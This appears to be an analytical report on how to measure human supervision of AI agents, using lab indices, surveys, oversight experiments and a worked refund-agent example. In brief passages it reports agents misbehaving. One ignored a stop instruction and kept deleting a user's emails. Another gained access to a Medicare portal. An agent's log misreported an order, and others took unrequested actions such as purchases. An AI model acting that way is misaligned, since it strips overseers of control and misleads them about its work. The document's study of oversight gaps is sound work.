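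Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, grades work by how people and AI divide it. Its R&D Automation Index applies a scale that Epoch AI designed for AI research and development. The levels and shares below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, except that the shares for AL3 and for the levels below it were calculated by subtraction.

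| Level | Division of work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | Under 10 per cent, together with AL1 and AL2 |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI helps, but does less than at AL3 | Included above |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64 per cent |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a human supervises | 26 per cent |
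| AL5 | AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a human | None |

The share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent in February. The scale itself may explain part of this steep rise. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest change in how people worked would have moved them all above it within a few months. The definitions also mix capability with actual use. In Mint's account, AL4 means that AI "can" complete most of a task, but the index is supposed to describe how people actually do the work.

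To build the index, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records of July 2026, including messages on the chat service Slack. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude was therefore assessing its own contribution. The 26 per cent figure may still be right, but if Claude tends to exaggerate that contribution, the separate model may well share the tendency.

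The choice of tasks could also bias the index. If researchers hand their old work to Claude and take up new work that it can't do, an index based only on the old tasks will exaggerate how much Claude does. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that Anthropic compared the July tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new tasks for humans. The weighting of the tasks also matters. Press accounts describe 26 per cent of "the work", which could mean 26 per cent of the tasks or of the hours, and the two shares could differ widely if Claude leads mostly on small jobs.

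Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or over 21,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

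That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. Almost all of this activity is an automated safeguard, not human supervision, so a system can have "100 per cent of actions monitored" while people see hardly any of them. Human supervision also extends beyond the 50 transcripts, because researchers direct and check their own agents, but the monitoring figures don't show how often they do so.

Outside evaluators could check such claims, and Anthropic has said that it will give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In a first attempt at such a check, METR examined non-public evidence about how far AI speeds up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its highest-level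 conclusions about risk, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where another evaluator might have disagreed.

### Initiative and consultation

A business with an ordinary agent needs something simpler than a 542-node index. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) propose a continuous score for each task instead of one level for the whole agent. They focus on supply chains, where an agent might reorder stock or negotiate with suppliers. The score has three dimensions (user delegation, consultation and collaboration), and a firm can keep monitoring it while the agent is in use. They distinguish authority, or which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, or how independently it makes them in practice. This is close to the difference between autonomy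 granted and autonomy exercised.

An assessor can calculate two rates from such a log. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent set itself, without a request from a person. The consultation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent asked a person before continuing. Other things being equal, an agent with a higher initiative rate and a lower consultation rate is more autonomous. Trumpler and colleagues also count involvement by other AI systems, which an assessor has to exclude when measuring human supervision.

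Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which the firms in a supply chain order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between autonomy and costs. Higher autonomy helped the firms nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. They take this as support for treating autonomy as separate from capability. The weak link is consistent with that view, but it could also arise because the score measures autonomy badly.

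### The refund agent's log

Suppose the refund agent handles 200 cases in a later month and makes 1,000 tool calls, consisting of 600 lookups, 200 refunds and 200 replies to customers. In 60 of the cases, an employee approves the refund before the agent issues it. Fifty of these refunds exceed the 100-dollar limit, and the agent chooses to ask about the other ten. The 60 approved refunds total 9,000 dollars. The other 140, mostly partial refunds on cheap items, total 2,000 dollars. The employee takes no other part in the work.

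| What the shop counts | With a person involved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 60 | 1,000 | 6 per cent |
| Cases | 60 | 200 | 30 per cent |
| Dollars refunded | 9,000 | 11,000 | 82 per cent |

A vendor advertising the agent's independence could truthfully say that it makes 94 per cent of its tool calls without human involvement. A shop reassuring its bank could also truthfully say that an employee approves 82 per cent of the money. An analyst might count every call as supervised if the agent has a human approval step somewhere, and arrive at 100 per cent.

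The share of tool calls is the least useful of these measures because it depends on how the developer divided up the work. If the vendor replaced each lookup with two smaller ones, the agent would make 1,600 calls and the employee's share would fall below 4 per cent, though her work would be the same. The share of cases is better for planning staff time and also shows that 140 customers received a decision that nobody at the shop had seen.

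Money is the natural denominator for financial risk, but the 82 per cent makes the shop's risk look smaller than it was, because it reflects only what the agent actually paid. The settings allowed the agent to pay up to 100 dollars in each of the 140 unapproved cases, or 14,000 dollars in total, which is seven times what it did pay.

You can't tell from any of the three shares that the employee approved only refunds. Nobody checked the 200 replies, and one of them might have promised a customer a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the calls in its sample were irreversible. Such emails made up 20 per cent of the refund agent's calls, with no human involvement.

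The initiative and consultation rates also depend on the unit. If a task is a case, the initiative rate is zero, because customers started all 200 cases. If a task is a single tool call, the rate is close to 100 per cent, because the agent chose nearly every step itself. The consultation rate per case is 5 per cent if it includes only the ten questions the agent chose to ask, and 30 per cent if it also includes the 50 refunds held back under the shop's limit. Raising the limit to 5,000 dollars would end those 50 holds but might not affect the ten questions.

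A buyer who wants to compare two agents should therefore ask for the counts, separated by kind of action, along with the amounts of money involved. The buyer can calculate these percentages from the counts, but can't work backwards to the counts from a figure such as "94 per cent autonomous".

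## Asking builders and operators how closely people supervise

Even complete counts from a log leave out whatever happens outside the software. Suppose the shop's employee checks the bank statement every Friday and phones any customer whose refund looks odd. That is supervision, but it isn't recorded in the refund agent's log. The log also doesn't include the reason the limit is 100 dollars, or who has to put things right when the agent pays the wrong person. An assessor has to ask people for this information. Surveys and interviews also reach firms that would never hand over their logs, although the answers depend on people's memory and candour.

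### Supervision that leaves no record

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. They found four forms of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. Counting interruptions would miss most of this. A developer who spends half an hour restricting the agent's access and correcting its plan may never need to interrupt it, and by that count she would look less careful than a colleague who typed a vague request and then stopped the agent five times.

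Interviews can also reveal less supervision than the records suggest. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, mostly with the help of such agents. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Others admitted accepting code they did not understand because it worked. If a firm requires a named approver for every change, its log could look the same even after the approvers stop reading the changes.

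Neither study can show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as their interviewers, and 15 of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees worked at large technology firms.

### Ten steps at most

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is probably the fullest survey of limits on deployed agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers collected 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot with real users. The researchers report that 68 per cent of these systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent take at most four.

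Every question was optional, and only 60 of the 86 respondents answered this one, so 68 per cent is about 41 systems. Across all 86 systems, the share could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if the other 26 could all take more than ten steps, to 78 per cent, if none of them could.

The interviews better explain why builders set limits. Teams mentioned the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and the time long runs take. Much of this came from a worry about reliability. Many teams had no ready-made test for their kind of work and relied on experts to review the results. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works alone within each stage but cannot depart from this sequence. Six teams gave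 their agents read-only access, so an engineer had to carry out whatever the agent proposed. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment.

Anthropic suggests that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. In the firms described here, short runs were often the result of a deliberate rule, which usage records would not show. But the builders' reasons don't refute Anthropic's suggestion, because a team that cannot test its agent properly also cannot tell whether its limit is too strict.

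The survey question is less precise than the headline result. Respondents reported how many steps "can execute autonomously until user input is required", which concerns the autonomy granted. "User" meant whoever mainly uses the system, which could be another program or, for 40 per cent of the systems, an outside customer. An agent that stops to ask a customer for an order number therefore requires "user input", although the customer doesn't supervise it.

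The refund agent could go at either end of this scale. Its operator could reasonably answer "four or fewer", because the agent settled the cracked kettle case in three tool calls and the next case began with another customer's email. She could also answer that there is no limit, because the agent can issue small refunds all night with nobody at the shop.

### Judging quality is a different activity

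Pan and colleagues also report that 74 per cent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. They asked builders which methods gave them confidence that the system consistently produced good outputs, so the figure describes how builders judge quality rather than how closely people supervise agents. The human methods included expert review, checking citations, collecting ratings from a crowd, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). A builder could truthfully choose one of these because experts tested the agent before launch, even if nobody has looked at its work since.

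Only 31 respondents answered, so the 74 per cent represents 23 systems. Respondents could select several methods, and about half said they used a model as a judge. The answers therefore show that most of these builders use human evaluation, but not that they depend on it "primarily".

Evaluation and supervision sometimes overlap. In two of the interviewed teams, a model scores its confidence in each output and sends the low-confidence ones to an expert, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This counts as supervision if the expert can still change the outcome. At the shop, replaying 200 old refund requests is evaluation and holding the coffee-machine refund is supervision, but the employee does both if she reads ten of the agent's replies every Monday and writes to any customer it has misled.

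### Healthcare

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, researchers and clinicians. Nearly all of them said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, although vendors have sold some medical systems as agents that can reason and act by themselves. One interviewee called the systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant that helps to program deep brain stimulators and cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

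The interviewees gave reasons that usage records would not contain. Clinicians are legally and ethically responsible for the patient whether or not they use AI, so a surgeon who is "on the hook" has good reason to distrust a tool. Hospitals also need consistent answers, and one interviewee had seen a system find four suitable clinical trials for a patient on one run and none on another. Developers have had more success with billing, scheduling and note-taking, where mistakes usually do less harm.

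Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that responsibility is spread so widely that effectively no one holds it. Developers call their systems mere tools, and the organisations that deploy them point to the vendors' promises. Yet they also say that the clinician is liable in every case. The problem seems to be mainly that the responsible person had little say in how the system works, rather than that nobody is responsible.

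The study is good evidence of a gap between marketing and use, but weaker evidence that no autonomous clinical system exists. Only two of the 20 interviewees, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, are listed as clinical end users, and the "0%" is one person's impression rather than a measurement. A single round of interviews also can't establish the study's claim that autonomy in deployment is decreasing.

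### Surveys from 2026

More capable models have appeared since Pan and colleagues collected their answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a later check, at least for software work, based on interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and a subsequent survey of 115. Like Dhanorkar and colleagues, Salerno and colleagues found that people set limits beforehand, follow the agent as it runs, or review its work afterwards. How closely people look depends on the risk of the action, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. The same person may therefore supervise one task closely and another hardly at all, and a single answer about their habits would not show this difference. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

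Larger surveys give percentages but less detail. According to SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026), 63 per cent of 1,100 developers and technology professionals rarely or never let agents complete tasks unsupervised. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 53 per cent of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review riskier ones, while 13 per cent run agents fully autonomously. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 36 per cent said humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26 per cent said humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 20 per cent did not know how their organisation supervised AI.

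The refund agent's shop would clearly belong to the Cloud Security Alliance's 53 per cent, which would make it look careful. It would look rather lax in ISACA's poll, where it would fall outside the 36 per cent because nobody approves most of what the agent does.

### Steps, systems and organisations

"Most agents are supervised" can be true or false of the same industry depending on whether the speaker counts agents or organisations. For example, an industry might consist of a bank and four shops, where a person approves either all of an agent's steps or none of them. An organisation counts as supervised if most of its agents are.

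| Situation | Steps supervised | Systems supervised | Organisations supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank supervises its one agent, which takes 10,000 steps. Each shop has one unsupervised agent, which takes 1,000. | 71 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The bank supervises its ten agents, which take 100 steps each. Each shop has one unsupervised agent, which takes 1,000. | 20 per cent | 71 per cent | 20 per cent |
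| The bank leaves its ten agents unsupervised, and they take 1,000 steps each. Each shop supervises its one agent, which takes 100. | 4 per cent | 29 per cent | 80 per cent |

These four figures are percentages of different things, so none can be used to confirm or refute another. Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of tool calls, or individual steps, involve a person. Pan and colleagues' 68 per cent is a share of systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance's 53 per cent is a share of organisations. The 63 per cent reported by SecurityBrief is a share of people, several of whom may work with the same agent.

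### How the answers go wrong

The people who answer a survey are rarely typical. Pan and colleagues recruited theirs through events for agent builders, an online course and professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because enthusiasts may give their agents more freedom than most, but teams that are proud of their safeguards may be more willing to talk about them. Zapier, which sells automation software, deliberately limited its July 2026 survey of 518 American managers and executives to companies that already had a policy on governing AI, so its results can't describe companies without one.

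Respondents also report policy as if it were practice. The consultancy KPMG found that 63 per cent of organisations require human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22 per cent in early 2025, but an executive who reports such a requirement may not know whether anyone follows it. The shop's owner could truthfully say that every refund above 100 dollars needs approval without knowing that his employee approves them unread. People can also be wrong about their own habits. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

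The third problem is that "intervention" can mean approving an action, answering a question, correcting a mistake or shutting the agent down. This may help explain why two surveys found opposite trends. KPMG reported a steep rise in required validation, but *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reported that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk actions had fallen from 40 to 25 per cent in six months. Krishna's figures come from a survey by JumpCloud, which sells IT management software. Both trends could be real, because a firm can start checking finished outputs while it stops approving actions in advance. The surveys may also have reached different firms.

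Some answer options are themselves ambiguous. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 39 per cent restricted agents to "supervised use cases or noncore processes". This option would include an unsupervised agent that orders stationery, because ordering stationery is a noncore process.

### Five questions for the refund agent's operator

Every firm in a survey has to get the same questions, but an assessor at the shop can ask about particular cases and follow up. Asking the owner and the employee these questions separately is worthwhile, since the owner knows the rules and the employee knows what she does.

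1. **Which of the agent's actions did a person look at last month, and how many of each kind?** "We approve the large refunds" is a policy. "She opened 60 refunds and none of the 200 replies" is an answer, and the assessor can compare it with the log.
2. **What do you check outside the agent's own screens?** The Friday look at the bank statement would come up here. The assessor should ask to see last Friday's.
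3. **When did somebody last overrule the agent, and what happened?** Lyu and colleagues asked for concrete incidents because builders tend to give idealised accounts of their own systems. If nobody at the shop can remember one, either the agent is very good or people have stopped looking.
4. **Why is the limit 100 dollars, and what would make you change it?** The owner may have chosen it after studying past errors, or because it was a round number. In the second case, he has no particular reason to keep it when the vendor suggests 500.
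5. **If the agent pays the wrong customer at nine in the evening, who finds out, and who has to put it right?** The employee went home at six. If the owner names her and she names the vendor, nobody is supervising the agent at night.

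## Checking whether supervision catches errors

The shop's owner could name the refund agent's supervisor, show the approval screen and print a log of her decisions without knowing how many wrong refunds she stops. An assessor can estimate that number from the probabilities that an error reaches her, that she recognises it, and that she can still act in time.

Suppose the agent gets 100 refunds wrong over a year. Thirty of them reach the employee, because they exceed the 100-dollar limit or because the agent asks about them. She spots 60 per cent of those errors and stops the payment in 90 per cent of the cases she spots.

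100 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 16.2

Her supervision therefore stopped about 16 of the 100 errors. Of the other 84, 70 never reached her, she missed 12 that did, and she noticed about two too late to stop them.

The same calculation helps the owner decide what to improve. The employee now stops 16 errors. She would stop 27 if she recognised every error she saw, and 18 if she had a faster way to block payments. Sending her twice as many of the errors would raise the total to 32, but only if she read the extra refunds as carefully as the old ones. If the shop sent her every refund and her recognition rate fell below 18 per cent, she would stop fewer errors than she does now. Because her recognition rate can change with the number of refunds she reviews, an assessor has to measure all three probabilities under the same arrangement.

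Counting errors also understates how much money she saves, because she mostly sees large refunds. If the 30 errors that reach her average 250 dollars and the other 70 average 40 dollars, she prevents about 39 per cent of the loss.

### Why people miss errors in front of them

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument, automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the experience they need when the automation fails. For example, an employee who no longer settles ordinary refunds may gradually become worse at recognising unusual ones.

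Later research, which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, describes two related habits. Complacency means monitoring a reliable system less, as when an employee doesn't open the order record. Automation bias means deferring to the system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. An employee with this bias opens the record but reads it as confirming what the agent proposed. Hiding the agent's recommendation until she has read the record might reduce the bias, but it would do little to reduce complacency.

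Some errors are hard for even an attentive person to recognise. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people AI translations beside the original text. For simple stories, people gave higher ratings to translations that kept more of the original. For complex literary and philosophical prose, the ratings showed no reliable difference. Participants rated overall quality, so the study doesn't measure error detection, but it suggests that showing people the evidence is of limited use if they can't evaluate it. For example, an employee handling a warranty dispute may have clear photographs of a burnt circuit board but be unable to tell whether the customer caused the damage.

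Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. This could happen at the shop if the owner, who would never let the agent issue large refunds alone, accepts the arrangement because an employee approves them. She stops only 54 per cent of the errors that reach her (60 per cent of 90 per cent), so nearly half still go through. Her checks are useful, but they don't justify treating large refunds as safe. Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than humans in the loop.

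### Experiments on supervising agents

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a "silent" defect, which made the agent's code wrong but still let it pass the checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, test it with their own inputs, question the agent and edit the result.

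They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome, or 39 per cent. Every defect reached a person, so the losses came from recognition and action. The researchers traced where each attempt failed:

| Stage | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Usable outcomes | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
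| This produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant understood the evidence | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the second and third rows, where people reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its own code. A log would record this as supervision, although these checks were unlikely to reveal the defect.

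Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

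*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without software backgrounds on everyday tasks. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the assistant had been given, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

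| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60 per cent | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then prompts | 44 | 10 | 54 per cent | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40 per cent | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants in its group, who saw them among fewer distractions. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but blocked no more of the actions. Fatigue from too many prompts therefore seems a poor explanation for what people missed in this short session, though it could still matter over a working week.

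The standing rules did worst mainly because participants avoided using them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan's design doesn't show why this group approved so much more than the others. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

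Yan also decided which actions counted as "unrequested", based on the assigned tasks. Between 84 and 100 per cent of people in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, so some of the approvals counted as failures probably just reflected people's preferences. Fewer cases would be ambiguous at the shop, where a refund is either owed or not.

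*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended in a wrong result. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The basket contained only two items, but she believed the agent's log, which listed all three.

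The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A shop that bought a clearer approval screen could easily get the same result, even though its employee would report that her work had become easier.

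These rates can't simply replace the 60 per cent in the refund calculation. Two thirds of the coding tasks contained a defect and 39 per cent of the assistant's actions were unrequested, whereas the refund agent got only 5 per cent of cases wrong in the owner's replay. People who rarely encounter errors may check less carefully for them. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments stood to lose real money, and one of the programmers admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues also criticise controlled studies of human oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks.

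### Approving steps, reviewing plans and watching

The form of supervision determines which errors can reach a person at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For the refund agent, the alternatives look like this:

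| Form of supervision | What the employee sees | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Every refund, one at a time, before payment | One wrong refund in a long queue, or harm spread over several refunds |
| Review of a plan | How the agent intends to handle a batch of requests | A wrong amount or order number in a single case |
| Monitoring with interruption | A live list of what the agent is doing | Whatever happens while she looks away |

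Step-by-step approval is particularly weak at catching harm spread over several steps. If an agent refunds 90 dollars twice on a single 90-dollar order, each payment looks acceptable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this problem by giving 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt. Two of the prompts contain the same facts, but one lists earlier actions by time and the other links them to their cumulative consequences. Comparing those two groups separates the effect of having the information from the effect of how the screen arranges it, which a vendor's comparison of an old and a new screen usually can't do.

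Plan review may prevent errors more than it helps people catch them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies in a live web environment with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

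Suppose that reviewing a plan reduces the refund agent's errors from 100 to 60 and leaves the three probabilities in the calculation unchanged. The employee then stops fewer errors, about 10 instead of 16, but only about 50 get through instead of 84. An assessor should therefore report the number of errors that remain as well as the share that people catch.

Monitoring, by contrast, lets the person see what the agent does and not only what it proposed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise while the agent runs. Anthropic's records suggest that experienced users move from approving actions to interrupting them. But monitoring works only while somebody is watching. In interviews before the coding experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube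 while the agent worked. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to do something else while their agent ran. If the employee watches the live list for a quarter of the day, she has a chance to see only about a quarter of the errors on it, unless she goes back over what she missed.

### What an approval rate can show

Product logs record how often people approve an agent's requests, but a rate near 100 per cent may mean either that people are rubber-stamping the requests or that the requests were good. If 57 of the 60 refunds an agent proposes in a month are correct, a perfect supervisor approves 95 per cent and one who approves everything unread approves 100 per cent, a difference of only three decisions.

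In Yan's figures, people who had to decide on every action approved about 73 per cent of them. Allowing every necessary action and denying every unrequested one would have meant approving 61 per cent. The two rates differ by only 12 points, although the participants let through 40 per cent of the actions they were supposed to stop. The approval rate for requests that an assessor knows to be wrong is more informative, but an ordinary log doesn't identify those requests.

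A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. They may have grown used to the code and stopped looking closely, as the title suggests, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned which faults don't matter. The study compares 108 reviewers across different agents, since an improvement in one agent's code should show up only in reviews of that agent. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out that several agents improved over the same period.

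People's accounts of their own habits provide better evidence of approval fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1 per cent of respondents said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

Fatigue can also lead people to turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people prefer to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because these are reports of problems, they don't show how often automatic approval works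 without harm. They show that some approvals that look careless were given to prompts that even a careful person couldn't have judged.

### Review capacity

Supervisors may check work less carefully when they have more of it to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changed at a software company as its output grew. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of new ones as written by AI.

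| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Share with a written human comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have given about as much detailed attention as before, but the company spread it over far more code. If the figures in the table share a baseline, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

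The extra code did not visibly damage quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The flat rates also can't show whether human review had been catching many errors. If it hadn't, reducing review would barely change the rates.

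This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller changes. But if the shop's refund requests triple and the same employee approves the large ones, the share of errors that reaches her may stay at 30 per cent while her time for each request falls by two thirds.

Agents also differ in how much review they need, even when their accuracy is similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

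### Acting in time

A person who notices an error also needs a way to stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. She noticed and told it to stop, but it carried on. Her instruction was text that the model could fail to follow, whereas the shop's 100-dollar limit is built into the software that issues the refund. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a person needs to be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. Asking for confirmation after an irreversible action notifies the person but gives them no control over it.

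Detecting an action can also take much longer than the action itself. In one incident involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, an AI agent gained access to an online portal in June 2026. People discovered this in August, and the government was told in September. Reviewing records two months later can help limit the damage and prevent a repeat, but it can't prevent the original access. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective at managing the risks of such systems.

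A shop employee who checks the bank statement every Friday may still be in time to have the payment company reverse a wrong refund that an AI agent issued on Monday. An assessor should compare how long the employee takes to find an error with the time available to undo it. The assessor has to measure that delay from the agent's mistake. Measuring from when the employee opened the case would make it seem that she caught a wrong refund quickly even if it had waited all weekend.

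### Where the output is easy to test

Supervision can work well when a test reveals the error. In the coding experiment, people readily identified defects that made the visible checks fail. Participants had to get these checks to pass before submitting their work, which helped, but a company can adopt the same rule.

A good test can also make a subtle error obvious. The silent defect that participants found most often was in a billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund could see that the balance wasn't zero. Participants fixed 75 per cent of these defects, against 8 per cent in the hardest task. Neither defect triggered the supplied checks, so the difference probably came from how easily people could think of a test that exposed the defect.

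Software can test much of the refund agent's work in this way. It can hold any refund that exceeds the price of the order, repeats an earlier refund or goes to a different account. The employee would then have more time for cases that no such rule can settle, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked or the customer dropped it. But she may mistake a passed test for proof that the whole refund is right. One participant in the coding experiment assumed that the solution was correct because the checks had passed.

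### A check with planted errors

The shop can measure its own three probabilities by planting errors in cases where it already knows the correct outcome. The owner should tell the employee that test cases will appear and that he is testing the arrangement, but not which cases are tests. After she decides on a planted refund or reply, the software must intercept it so that no money moves and no customer receives a message.

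A tester feeds wrong cases in at the start of the process, as if the agent had produced them, to find out how many errors reach her. They should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including small refunds and two payments on the same order, and some should arrive after six o'clock. The tester also puts wrong refunds directly into her approval queue to measure how many she recognises. She sees about 720 refunds a year, so 50 planted ones would make up roughly one in fifteen. If she caught 30, her recognition rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Planting 200 would halve the margin, but so many errors would probably make her more alert than usual.

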